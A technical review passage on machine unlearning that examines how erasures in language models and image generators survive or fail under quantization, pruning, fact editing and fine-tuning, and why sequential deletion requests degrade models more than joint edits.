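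The order-free error also assumes that the developer can choose the order. Deletion requests often arrive after release, when the model is already compressed. To unlearn first, the developer would have to keep the uncompressed weights, apply the unlearning to them and compress them again.

### Why unlearning first usually worked better

The next table gives the other pairs for RMU and GD, with 25% of the weights pruned or with 4-bit quantization. Each cell lists the WMDP score and then the MMLU score.

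| Pair | Unlearning first | Compression first |
|---|---|---|
| RMU and Wanda | 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.57 |
| RMU and SparseGPT | 0.28 / 0.56 | 0.31 / 0.57 |
| RMU and AWQ | 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.55 |
| GD and Wanda | 0.35 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| GD and SparseGPT | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.48 |
| GD and AWQ | 0.24 / 0.35 | 0.24 / 0.42 |
| GD and GPTQ | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.56 |

Counting the GPTQ example, unlearning first gave the lower WMDP accuracy in six of eight pairs, but in three of those six the difference was only 0.03. The gradient ascent results are less informative, because gradient ascent alone lowered WMDP accuracy only to 0.46 and cut MMLU accuracy to 0.50.

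Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that compression changes how a model encodes knowledge, which makes precise updates harder, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is their procedure. In the compression-first runs, they compressed the model, decompressed it for editing, as most compression methods require, and then compressed it again. The first quantization moves each weight to one of a few permitted values. If the second uses the same values, it undoes any edit that moved a weight less than halfway to the next value. This can't be the whole explanation, since AWQ showed no such penalty. RMU is also very sensitive to its settings, and a compressed model may need different ones.

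Unlearning before compression doesn't guarantee that the knowledge stays removed either. GD lowered the WMDP score to 0.26, but then pruning 45% of the weights with Wanda raised it to 0.46. The same pruning without any unlearning gave 0.50, so most of the removed knowledge had returned. Pruning as many weights with SparseGPT instead raised the score only to 0.28.

GD's MMLU scores after quantization are hard to interpret. The score fell from 0.52 to 0.35 even at 8 bits, although 8-bit quantization did not lower the original model's score. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and the GD training may have been unstable.

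### Editing facts before or after unlearning

When editing and unlearning were combined, the result depended mostly on the unlearning method. Each cell below gives the success rate of the fact edits, followed by WMDP accuracy.

| Editor | RMU, edit first | RMU, unlearn first | GD, edit first | GD, unlearn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.99 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.29 |
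| MEMIT | 0.96 / 0.29 | 0.97 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.26 | 0.93 / 0.28 |
| LoRA | 1.00 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 1.00 / 0.54 |

RMU left nearly all the new facts intact with every editor. GD destroyed about 40% to 70% of them when run after the edit, and gradient ascent destroyed them all.

The order in which RMU and MEMIT were applied may have made almost no difference because they changed different layers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues checked this by having both methods change the same layers, and the order still made almost no difference. They conclude that RMU's precision matters more than the separation between layers, since RMU redirects activations only for prompts related to its target. The edited facts were also far removed from hazardous biology or cybersecurity. A harder test would be to edit a fact about a person whose other data the developer has to delete.

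Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that editing does not disrupt forgetting except with gradient ascent, but their table shows another exception. After GD had lowered WMDP accuracy to 0.26, 50 unrelated fact edits with LoRA raised it to 0.54, close to the original 0.58. The order-free error for this pair is 0.30, which does not reflect this rebound because it records only the better order. Developers are likely to use the worse order, unlearning first, when they remove dangerous knowledge before release and correct facts later.

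### Rounding away an erasure

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested existing unlearning methods on MUSE and found that quantization can bring back much of the removed knowledge, so the RMU example does not show that quantizing an unlearned model is safe in general.

One of those methods combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. On the books part of MUSE, the edited model kept 13% of the knowledge it was meant to lose, but after quantization it had about 89%.

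*QUAIL* (2026) explains the mechanism with simple uniform rounding. With $N$ bits, the permitted values lie a distance

$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

apart, and quantization moves each weight to the nearest one. If unlearning changes a weight by less than $\Delta/2$, the original and edited weights often round to the same value. When this happens to most weights, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original.

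Suppose the weights span a range of 0.32 and unlearning moves each of them by 0.001. At 4 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.02, so a weight at a random position has a 5% chance of rounding to a different value. At 8 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.00125 and the chance is 80%. This fits the results of *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which repeated the test with Llama-2-7B. Quantization did the most damage at 4 bits, and 8-bit models kept more of the unlearning. With plain gradient ascent, the model lost almost all its general ability, which is the only reason the unlearning seemed to survive even at 4 bits.

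Developers therefore face a trade-off between small updates, which protect the rest of the model but can vanish in rounding, and large ones, which survive rounding but may do more harm. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by making larger changes in a few selected layers, so that more of the edited weights cross a rounding boundary. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that work about equally well when changed slightly, so that rounding does little harm. On MUSE's news articles, this method widened the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8.0% compared with SURE, an earlier method.

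Other methods have had mixed results. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces MASC. After 4-bit quantization, its score for knowledge of the forget set rose by 9.43 points to 28.80 on news but fell by 5.42 points to 25.48 on books. The rise on news is less alarming because the score stayed below the 33.1 of the retrained model in the original MUSE experiments. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on MUSE or WMDP, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. KUDA and RMU both change internal representations, which may be why they withstand quantization better than the methods in the 2024 test, though no experiment here isolates that cause.

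### Fine-tuning an image generator on other people

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether concepts erased from an image generator stay erased after ordinary fine-tuning. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model on images of the same general kind as the targets. These images did not show the targets and were not chosen to bring them back. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on 250 images of ten other celebrities.

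The other targets were Iron Man, cars, ships, birds and four kinds of unsafe content. The table shows the percentage of test images in which a detector still found the target, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
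| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff shows rebound most clearly, because it had removed the celebrities and objects almost completely. Some other methods' final scores are high partly because they erased poorly. SalUn had left the objects recognisable in 83.1% of images before fine-tuning. The objects MACE erased did not return at all, although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest rebound for MACE on all four tasks.

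UCE held up best, but it had barely reduced unsafe content in the first place. The table also has no retention scores, and in some other tests with 100 targets, UCE badly damaged the model's ability to generate celebrities it was meant to keep. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they focused on settings where the models stayed useful after erasure.

Fine-tuning can bring back erased concepts even when only ten were erased. After MACE was used to erase ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 images raised recognition of those people to 12%, and a longer run on 50 images raised it to 16%. In other researchers' tests, recognition was below 2% immediately after MACE erased ten people. With UCE, recognition was 0.4% before fine-tuning and no higher afterwards. The number of targets clearly affected the rebound only for ESD, where the rebound grew as more targets were erased.

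Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Celebrities erased with ESD returned there too, rising from 29.1% to 92.9%, while those erased with UCE stayed below 1%.

Erased objects rarely appeared in response to prompts for something else, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane. The highest rate was 0.8% of 2,000 prompts, after SDD had erased five objects.

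To explain how unrelated images can have this effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified model that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy image $x_t$ by a matrix $W$. Erasure sets the part of $W$ that acts in the target's directions $C$ to zero. If $P_C$ is the projection onto those directions, the gradient of the ordinary training loss there is

$$P_C\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

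where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the image. The gradient is not zero, so fine-tuning starts to rebuild what the erasure removed. The paper turns this into a lower bound that depends on the overlap between the target's directions and those of the new data. A linear model can show why rebound is possible, but it cannot predict how large it will be in Stable Diffusion or why UCE resists it.

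The "unrelated" images in the celebrity test were still pictures of celebrities, so fine-tuning on landscapes might do less harm. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar return of Van Gogh's style after fine-tuning on unrelated data. It proposes an extra step after erasure that identifies the weight changes most likely to restore the target and blocks them in later fine-tuning. This protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it keeps the restriction in place.

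### Fine-tuning a language model for another task

Language models can lose an erasure in the same way. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) removed WMDP's hazardous knowledge with NPO and RMU, then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems or on sorting news articles by topic. Both methods had worked well before the fine-tuning but lost their effect during it.

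When Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied RMU before pruning, quantization and fact editing, the erasure survived. This does not show that an erasure will survive training for a new task. Their fact edits with ordinary fine-tuning took only 25 steps, and even those raised the WMDP score slightly, from 0.29 to 0.32.

Longer unlearning may help keep forgotten facts from returning after fine-tuning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) fine-tuned several unlearned models on data unrelated to the forgotten facts. Only the paper's own method, JensUn, stayed effective, and only when unlearning had run for 400 steps instead of the default 200. After fine-tuning, that model answered 3% of the questions about forgotten facts correctly. The extra steps did not reduce the quality of its general answers, which judges preferred to the original model's about half the time.

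### Few tests of longer combinations

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also combined three changes: pruning with Wanda, editing with MEMIT and unlearning with RMU. MMLU stayed between 53.9% and 56.4% in all six orders, so combining the changes did not ruin the model's general knowledge. WMDP accuracy was about 31% in the two orders that began with pruning and about 28% in the other four. In their appendix, they nevertheless recommend compressing first, then unlearning, then editing. That order preserved the most general knowledge but led to less forgetting than the four that did not start with pruning.

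They repeated some pairs on Mistral 7B, and the order again made little difference to unlearning. But order had also mattered little for those pairs on Llama, and they did not repeat the tests with GD and GPTQ, which had produced the largest effects. For a third model, Yi 1.5 9B, they found no settings at which RMU worked.

The later studies mostly test one erasure followed by one other change, often on models from 2023 such as Llama-2-7B. Xu and colleagues, surveying work up to August 2026, treat persistence after updates as a separate kind of evidence and judge that existing work does not establish it. Suriyakumar and colleagues call for tests that alternate erasures with other updates over a long period. Even the three-change experiment includes only one unlearning request, so it cannot show whether several erasures would survive a year of fact edits, fine-tuning and new compressed releases.

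## Why a sequence of edits does more damage than one joint edit

When Lee and colleagues erased twelve styles one after another, the model collapsed, but a joint edit of the same twelve styles did much less harm. The number of targets therefore can't explain the difference. Researchers have proposed several other causes. The weights may end up too far from their original values, each edit may also change concepts that resemble its target, the side effects of separate edits may add up, or similar requests may remove the same words repeatedly. A good explanation has to account for both the damage and why a joint edit avoids most of it.

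### Distance from the original weights

Lee and colleagues measured how far Concept Ablation moved a model's weights from the original. After the first request, the sequential and joint models had drifted about equally. With further requests, the sequential model's drift grew steeply, while the joint edits stayed at nearly the same distance however many targets they covered. They also erased each concept from a fresh copy of the model, and these independent edits moved the weights about as far as the joint edits.

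The joint edit removes all twelve targets while moving the weights by roughly $d$, the distance that each separate edit moves them. If the twelve separate edits were perpendicular, their sum would move the weights by $\sqrt{12}\,d$, or about $3.5d$. If they all pointed the same way, it would move them by $12d$. The joint edit is therefore not the sum of the separate ones.

The number of training steps alone can't explain the extra drift, at least for this method. In the control described earlier, Lee and colleagues stopped both kinds of training at 99% unlearning accuracy. Erasing six targets took 2,100 steps either way, but the sequential model still ended up much further from the original. If the steps were of similar size in both runs, the joint run's steps must have cancelled one another out more. Lee and colleagues leave open which property of joint training keeps drift low.

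They use a Taylor expansion to link drift to damage. Let $L$ be the loss on retained concepts, $\nabla L$ its gradient and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives, both at the original weights $\theta_0$. With $d=\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$, and ignoring higher-order terms,

$$|L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)|\le\lVert\nabla L\rVert\,d+\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\,d^2$$

The gradient is small near the end of training, so the second term soon dominates. Doubling the distance then quadruples the damage the bound allows.

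A large upper bound on damage does not mean the damage is large. Take a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss $L=x^2$, starting from $(0,0)$. Moving the weights a distance $d$ raises the loss by at most $d^2$. Moving to $(0,10)$ does no damage, although the bound allows an increase of 100. Moving to $(1,0)$ raises the loss by 1, although the distance is only a tenth as large. Drift could also accompany damage without causing it, if repeated training both damages the model and moves the weights far from where they started.

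Some evidence suggests that how far a model's weights move matters less than the direction they move in. Wuerkaixi and colleagues added random noise to a language model's weights. At a noise level of 2%, the model's score on TOFU fell only from 0.8965 to 0.8958, and its score on a more varied set of texts fell from 0.764 to 0.732. But they were testing how sensitive the two test sets were, and they did not compare the size of the noise with the drift from unlearning.

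Lee and colleagues found something similar for an image generator. They moved the weights in random directions and measured how quickly the gradient of the retention loss changed. The gradient hardly changed close to the original model, which suggests that small edits are safe. It changed more further away, so the expansion is least accurate for the models that have drifted furthest, which are the ones whose collapse it is meant to explain.

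Random directions can also badly underestimate $\lVert H\rVert$, which is the largest curvature in any direction. If a model has a million weights and the loss curves in only one direction, with a curvature of 1,000, a random direction typically gives an estimate of about 1. Unlearning does not move the weights at random, so it may well move them in the direction where the loss curves most.

A model's behaviour does not change in proportion to the distance its weights move, even along a single line. When Lee and colleagues moved the weights gradually from the original model towards an edited one, the classifier recognised the target in nearly all images for most of the way, and then recognition dropped abruptly to zero.

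The better evidence that drift matters comes from experiments that reduce it. Lee and colleagues tried several additions that limit how far a sequence of edits moves the weights, and all of them improved retention. However, concepts from the other domain recovered more than concepts of the same kind as the target. Drift is one number for the whole model, so it can't explain why some concepts are damaged more than others.

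### Why similar concepts suffer most

The cross-attention layers can explain this. If an edit adds $\Delta W$ to a key or value matrix, the output changes by $\Delta W e_t$ for a target with embedding $e_t$ and by $\Delta W e_c$ for another concept with embedding $e_c$. These two changes differ by at most

$$\lVert\Delta We_c-\Delta We_t\rVert\le\lVert\Delta W\rVert\,\lVert e_c-e_t\rVert$$

If the embeddings are close together, the edit must therefore move both outputs in almost the same way. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and the edit should move the target's output by a vector $m$. The smallest change that does this is $\Delta W=me_t^T$, which moves the other concept's output by

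$$\Delta We_c=(e_t^Te_c)\,m$$

The factor in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. A concept with a cosine of 0.9 receives 90% of the target's change, and one with a cosine of 0.2 receives 20%. The developer can add terms that protect certain neighbours, but this may shift the damage to unprotected concepts, as in the two-number example for UCE.

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction by erasing the style "Abstractionism". The closer another style's embedding was to the target's, the more its keys and values changed and the less often the classifier recognised it afterwards. They describe both correlations as strong. The test covers one erased style, so the relation could be weaker for celebrities or objects.

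Similarity to the erased concept predicts which other concepts are damaged, but it doesn't explain why a sequence of edits does more damage than one joint edit. "Abstractionism" has the same neighbours whether the developer erases it alone, jointly with eleven other styles, or as the fifth of twelve requests.

Blocking the part of each update that acts on concepts similar to the target has had mixed results. Lee and colleagues got their best retention of related concepts over twelve requests this way. Wu and colleagues used the same technique for 100 celebrity edits, after which none of the celebrities meant to be retained was recognisable. The CLIP score on ordinary captions was 14.2, compared with 24.3 for Concept Ablation without the technique. They trained for 2,000 steps per request with the technique and 100 without it, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests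 that protecting similar concepts isn't enough to prevent damage from building up over a long sequence.

### How the effects of separate edits add up

Suppose each of 100 edits shifts the output for a retained concept by a vector of length 0.01. If the shifts are all perpendicular, the squared length of their sum is $100\times0.01^2=0.01$. If they all point the same way, it is $(100\times0.01)^2=1$. In general, if every pair of shifts has cosine $\rho$, the squared length is $0.01+0.99\rho$.

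| Cosine between any two shifts | Squared length of the total | Length of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a slight alignment between the shifts, with a cosine of 0.1, makes the squared total about eleven times as large as it would be if they were perpendicular.

A joint edit can avoid this problem because UCE penalises the total squared change $\lVert\Delta C_0\rVert^2$ that it makes to the outputs for retained concepts. In a sequence of 100 edits that each shift those outputs by 0.01, each edit has its own penalty of $0.01^2$. The penalties add up to only 0.01, even if the shifts are perfectly aligned and the true squared error is 1. A joint edit with the same total effect would have a penalty of 1, so minimising the objective would favour a different solution. UCE's penalty on the size of the weight change likewise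 restrains the total change in a joint edit, but only the latest change in a sequence.

Wu and colleagues analyse where the alignment comes from. They consider closed-form edits that each redirect a single token, so that every edit has rank one. That means it is the product of a column vector and a row vector, $\Delta_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^T$. For a target $c_i$ with anchor $c_*$, the UCE formula gives

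$$\alpha_i=W(c_*-c_i),\qquad \beta_i=\left(c_ic_i^T+C_0C_0^T+\lambda I\right)^{-1}c_i$$

For a prompt with embedding $c$, the edit adds $(\beta_i^Tc)\,\alpha_i$ to the output. The vector $\alpha_i$ is the direction of the shift, and the scalar $\beta_i^Tc$ measures how strongly the prompt triggers it.

Wu and colleagues define the interference for a prompt as the squared length of all the shifts together, minus that of the one edit $e$ that was supposed to affect it. For an unrelated prompt, there is nothing to subtract. Multiplying out the square gives

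$$\left\lVert\sum_i\Delta_ic\right\rVert^2-\lVert\Delta_ec\rVert^2=\sum_{(i,j)\neq(e,e)}(\beta_i^Tc)(\alpha_i^T\alpha_j)(\beta_j^Tc)$$

They then split the prompt's embedding into a part along the anchor and a part perpendicular to it, $c=s\,c_*+c_\perp$. With $a_i=\beta_i^Tc_*$, $r_i=\beta_i^Tc_\perp$ and $g_{ij}=\alpha_i^T\alpha_j$, the interference becomes

$$s^2\sum a_ia_jg_{ij}\;+\;\sum r_ir_jg_{ij}\;+\;2s\sum a_ir_jg_{ij}$$

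where each sum again leaves out the pair $(e,e)$.

The first sum comes from the shared anchor. If a developer redirects 100 celebrities to "person", a prompt whose embedding has a component along "person" can trigger all 100 edits. The second sum depends on how far the edits' output directions overlap, and the third combines both effects. If no edit changes the output for the anchor, every $a_i$ is zero and only the second sum remains. If the directions are also perpendicular, that sum has at most one term for each of the $N$ edits and grows in proportion to $N$. Otherwise it has about $N^2$ terms.

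The shared anchor also makes the output directions overlap, because every $\alpha_i$ contains $Wc_*$. Suppose the outputs for the anchor and all the targets have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Then $\alpha_i^T\alpha_j=1$ and $\lVert\alpha_i\rVert^2=2$, so the output directions for two unrelated targets have a cosine of 0.5. If each target had its own anchor, with an output perpendicular to all the others, the cosine would be 0.

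Lee and colleagues found that Concept Ablation, which trains the model and has no closed-form solution, changes the weights in highly correlated ways when it erases different targets with the same anchor. They suggest that this could be an advantage, because a shared anchor may confine the changes to one part of the model. But Wu and colleagues' analysis suggests that such confined changes are also more likely to accumulate.

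The decomposition holds algebraically for any set of rank-one edits, so it can't show that interference causes the collapse. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the squared changes in the outputs of 16 value matrices during the 100 celebrity edits. With SPEED, these changes grew steadily for ordinary captions, for the anchor "person" and for the erased celebrity Tom Cruise. With RECE, they exceeded the chart's range within ten edits. Both results are consistent with the quality of the images.

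UCE does not fit the pattern in which more interference means worse images. For the anchor, its final interference was a thousand times that of CEASE, the method Wu and colleagues propose. For ordinary captions and for Tom Cruise, its interference was slightly lower than CEASE's, but its images were far worse, with a CLIP score of 13.2 on ordinary captions compared with 26.2 for CEASE. The published chart doubles UCE's values, which puts its curves above those of CEASE, but Wu and colleagues disclose the doubling and report the exception. Several other methods also had less measured interference than CEASE and worse images.

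One possible reason is that the measurement covers only the value matrices, while UCE also changes the keys. Another is that squared length doesn't distinguish a change that ruins a picture from a harmless change of the same size. Measured interference can be used to track one method through a sequence of edits, but not to rank different methods reliably.

### Requests with the same words

Deletion requests for language models often resemble one another. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues give the example of two people who ask for the removal of texts that begin "My name is". Unlearning the first text makes both the name and the ordinary words around it less likely. Unlearning the second makes a different name less likely, along with the same ordinary words. The gradients for the shared words point in the same direction each time and add up, while those for the names don't.

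Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 90% after "My name", so the odds are 9 to 1, and each request multiplies these odds by $e^{-0.1}$. The probability is then

$$p_n=\frac{9e^{-0.1n}}{1+9e^{-0.1n}}$$

After ten requests it is 77%, and after 50 it is 6%. Each person's name has had only one such reduction, but the model can hardly write an introduction any more. Xu and colleagues show a similar curve. The probability of shared words falls to zero, and the model loses the distinctions that depend on them. Their curve is also an estimate rather than a measurement from an edited model.

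Overlap between the texts explains why 50 similar requests do more damage than 50 different ones, but it would harm a joint edit too. If a developer removed all 50 texts together, the batch would still contain "My name is" 50 times. As long as the gradients stay constant, removing the texts together or in sequence applies the same total update for these words. Explaining why a sequence does more damage than a joint edit therefore requires a further effect, such as gradients that change as the edits proceed.

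The cascading degradation that Wuerkaixi and colleagues found with half-forgotten targets is an effect of this kind. A logistic model, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from an input $x$, shows why unlearning such targets at the usual strength does extra damage. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, gradient ascent makes that answer less likely by moving the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient

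$$\nabla_\theta\log p=(1-p)\,x$$

When the model gives the answer a probability $p$ of 90%, the gradient is $0.1x$. If earlier requests have already reduced $p$ to 30%, the gradient is $0.7x$, so gradient ascent takes a step seven times as large on a fact the model has already partly forgotten. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that, for two correlated datasets, a fixed number of steps on the second moves this kind of model further if it has already unlearned the first.

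Joint erasure can avoid some of this because a single run can stop once all the targets are gone, while a sequence with fixed settings gives every request a full run. But a better stopping rule probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. In a control where Lee and colleagues stopped each edit at 99% accuracy, the sequential model still drifted further. Later targets also didn't consistently need less training. The fourth request took only 100 steps, the shortest run their checks allowed, but the fifth took 600.

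### When a new deletion leaves an earlier one unchanged

Deleting new content from a language model can also interfere with earlier deletions. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which a new deletion leaves an earlier one unchanged.

Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the forget loss of an earlier request $i$, and $g_i$ its gradient at the current weights. For a small update $\Delta\theta$, the loss changes by approximately $g_i^T\Delta\theta$. To first order, the earlier deletion therefore stays as it was if

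$$g_i^T\Delta\theta=0$$

Belieni and colleagues want to keep the loss from changing in either direction. A rise can bring the deleted content back, while a further fall deletes it more thoroughly than requested, which can reduce general ability.

Checking this condition directly is impractical. The developer would need the deleted data to recompute $g_i$, or would have to store a gradient as large as the model for every request. The structure of a linear layer offers a simpler test. If the layer multiplies its input $x$ by $W$, one example contributes a gradient of $\delta x^T$, where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The layer's share of the change in the loss is then the average over the earlier forget set of

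$$\delta^T(\Delta W\,x)$$

If, in every layer, $\Delta W\,x=0$ for every input $x$ from that set, the total is zero. The developer only has to store the main directions of these inputs, which takes far less space than storing the gradients.

This second condition is stricter than the first. Suppose the forget set contains two answers, and an update raises the loss for one by 0.3 and lowers it for the other by 0.3. The average loss is unchanged, although the model has forgotten the first answer more thoroughly and the second has started to return. With $\Delta W\,x=0$, neither answer changes.

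Belieni and colleagues prove that if the restriction covers every weight the training can change, the network's output for a protected example stays identical at any step size, not only for small updates. The first layer's output doesn't change, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on to the end of the network. Their experiments meet this condition only approximately, because the restriction accounts for only the main input directions and the optimizer modifies the update after the restriction is applied. The guarantee also doesn't cover a paraphrase of a deleted text if the paraphrase produces different layer inputs, and it can't undo earlier changes.

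In the image generator, requiring every $a_i$ to be zero gives a condition of the same form, $\Delta_ic_*=0$. The protected input is the anchor's embedding in the image generator, and the internal activity that deleted examples produce in the language model.

### Which explanations compete

Most of these explanations are parts of one account. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the weights from edit $i$, the squared drift after $n$ edits is

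$$\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_i\right\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2+2\sum_{i<j}\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle$$

Drift is therefore largest when the edits align, which may happen because of shared anchors or repeated words. Half-forgotten targets can make individual edits larger, which increases the first sum. Similarity determines which other concepts lie in the affected directions.

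The disagreement is about what a developer should control. If the damage comes from how far the edits move the model's weights, limiting the size of the edits should be enough. If it depends on direction, the same distance could be harmless in one direction and very damaging in another, and the developer would have to keep the edits from acting on particular inputs. The next table shows what happened when researchers removed one suspected cause at a time.

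| Intervention | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the anchor's output fixed | SPEED, 100 celebrities, FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) | 107.2 | 48.6 |
| Steer edits away from earlier output directions | Same | 107.2 | 59.7 |
| Both of the above | Same | 107.2 | 46.2 |
| Leave out repeated text | FIT, 300 requests, retention score (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
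| Protect the inputs of earlier deletions | NPO with retain term, 5 requests, utility (higher is better) | 0.496 | 0.532 |

Wu and colleagues' results in the first three rows are the strongest support for interference. Either restriction alone removes most of the increase in FID that both together remove, so they seem to prevent much of the same damage, as expected if a shared anchor also makes the output directions overlap. Recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 0.3% to 3.5%, so erasure became weaker, but this change is small compared with the gain in image quality.

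The evidence for repeated words is weaker. The difference Xu and colleagues found after 300 requests is not much larger than the uncertainty they report, about 0.05 to 0.06 for each score. Another part of FIT chooses a gentler or more aggressive unlearning method for each request, and without it the retention score fell to 0.07. In their experiments, the choice of unlearning method therefore had a much larger effect than whether the requests repeated one another.

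The experiment by Belieni and colleagues supports the idea that deleting the same things again reduces general ability. The gain in the table did not come from weaker forgetting, since the protected model also reproduced slightly less of the deleted text. With plain gradient ascent and a retain term, protection raised final utility much more, from 0.159 to 0.461, but part of that gain came from forgetting less. The word overlap between the protected model's answers and the deleted ones was 0.34, compared with 0.17 without protection. The experiment used only one random seed.

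None of these interventions completely separates the effect of the edits' direction from the effect of how far the weights drift. Blocking some directions also tends to shorten each update, so the protected models may have drifted less. A clearer test would compare a sequence of aligned edits with a sequence of nearly perpendicular ones, with equal drift and equally thorough forgetting in both. If only the aligned sequence ruined the model, distance could not be the main cause.

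## Methods designed for long sequences of requests

A developer who keeps the original weights can return to them each time a request arrives and erase the new target together with all the earlier ones, and so never has to edit an already edited model. Other methods avoid repeating the earlier erasures. They restrict each new edit, merge separately edited models, or leave the weights unchanged and intercept prompts about deleted content.

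| Strategy | Work for a new request | What the developer has to keep | Longest sequence in the tests below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the joint erasure | Grows with the number of targets | Original weights and all targets | 12 |
| Restrict each new edit | About the same each time | Varies, up to a growing record of past requests | 300 |
| Merge separate erasures | One erasure and a new merge | Original weights and every separate edit | 12 |
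| Leave the weights unchanged | Adapter training, or only storing the request | Adapter or stored requests, plus a detector | 300 |

### Repeating the joint erasure

Over 12 requests, joint erasure preserved far more than sequential erasure, but Lee and colleagues consider it too expensive to repeat for every request. If an edit needs $a$ training steps per target, $N$ requests take

$$a(1+2+\dots+N)=\frac{aN(N+1)}{2}$$

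steps, compared with $aN$ for sequential erasure. At 100 requests, repeated joint erasure would take about 50 times as many steps. In their six-request run, it took 2.7 times as many.

This objection is much weaker for closed-form edits. SPEED erases 100 celebrities jointly in about 5 seconds, not counting the time to prepare its retain list. Repeating that edit 100 times would take just over eight minutes. In the two joint tests with 100 celebrities, SPEED also kept about 95% of the unedited model's recognition rate for retained people. CEASE, the method Wu and colleagues propose, kept 93% after 100 separate edits, but the detectors differ, so the two-point gap is weak evidence that SPEED preserves recognition better. Wu and colleagues did not include repeated joint erasure among their baselines, and it may be the strongest baseline for erasing a list of names.

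Restarting from the original weights at each new request is harder with language models than with image generators, because the developer needs the forget sets of all earlier requests. Belieni and colleagues assume the developer no longer has these sets, which is realistic if people also want the original texts deleted. For an image generator, a list of names may be enough, though the list still records everyone who asked for removal. Restarting also discards any fact edits or fine-tuning done since release, so the developer has to redo them.

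### Smaller and more selective edits

Lee and colleagues tested several additions to existing erasure methods. One penalises the size of each update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta,\{c_n\})+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_{n-1}\rVert_p^p$$

With $p=1$, the penalty favours changing few weights, and with $p=2$ it spreads the change over many. Both versions measure distance from the previous model, so they limit total drift only indirectly. For example, twelve edits of length 1 in the same direction still move the model 12 units from its original weights.

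Selective fine-tuning changes only the weights that matter most for the current erasure. It ranks each weight $\theta_d$ by

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}}{\partial\theta_d}\,\theta_d\right|$$

which estimates how much the erasure loss would change if the weight became zero. Training then updates only a chosen percentage of weights at the top of the ranking.

Gradient projection protects concepts that resemble the target. A language model lists related concepts, and the method keeps those whose embeddings are close to the target's. With these embeddings as the columns of $C$ and $G$ as the gradient for a key or value matrix, the update uses

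$$G'=G\,(I-P),\qquad P=C(C^TC)^{-1}C^T$$

For any protected embedding $c$, $G'c=0$, so a plain gradient step leaves its key or value unchanged.

Protection also slows the erasure. If the target's embedding is $(1,0)$ and the only protected neighbour's is $(0.8,0.6)$, the part of the target's embedding that the update can use is $(0.36,-0.48)$. Each step moves the target's output only 36% as far as an unrestricted step would. If the neighbour's cosine similarity to the target is 0.95, the figure falls below 10%.

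All these additions improved retention over sequences of 12 styles and 12 objects. Gradient projection was best at preserving concepts of the same kind as the target, but selective fine-tuning preserved styles slightly better after objects were removed. Combining methods helped further. Gradient projection with selective fine-tuning was the best combination over six celebrities, and Lee and colleagues recommend it as a starting point.

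### CEASE's two constraints

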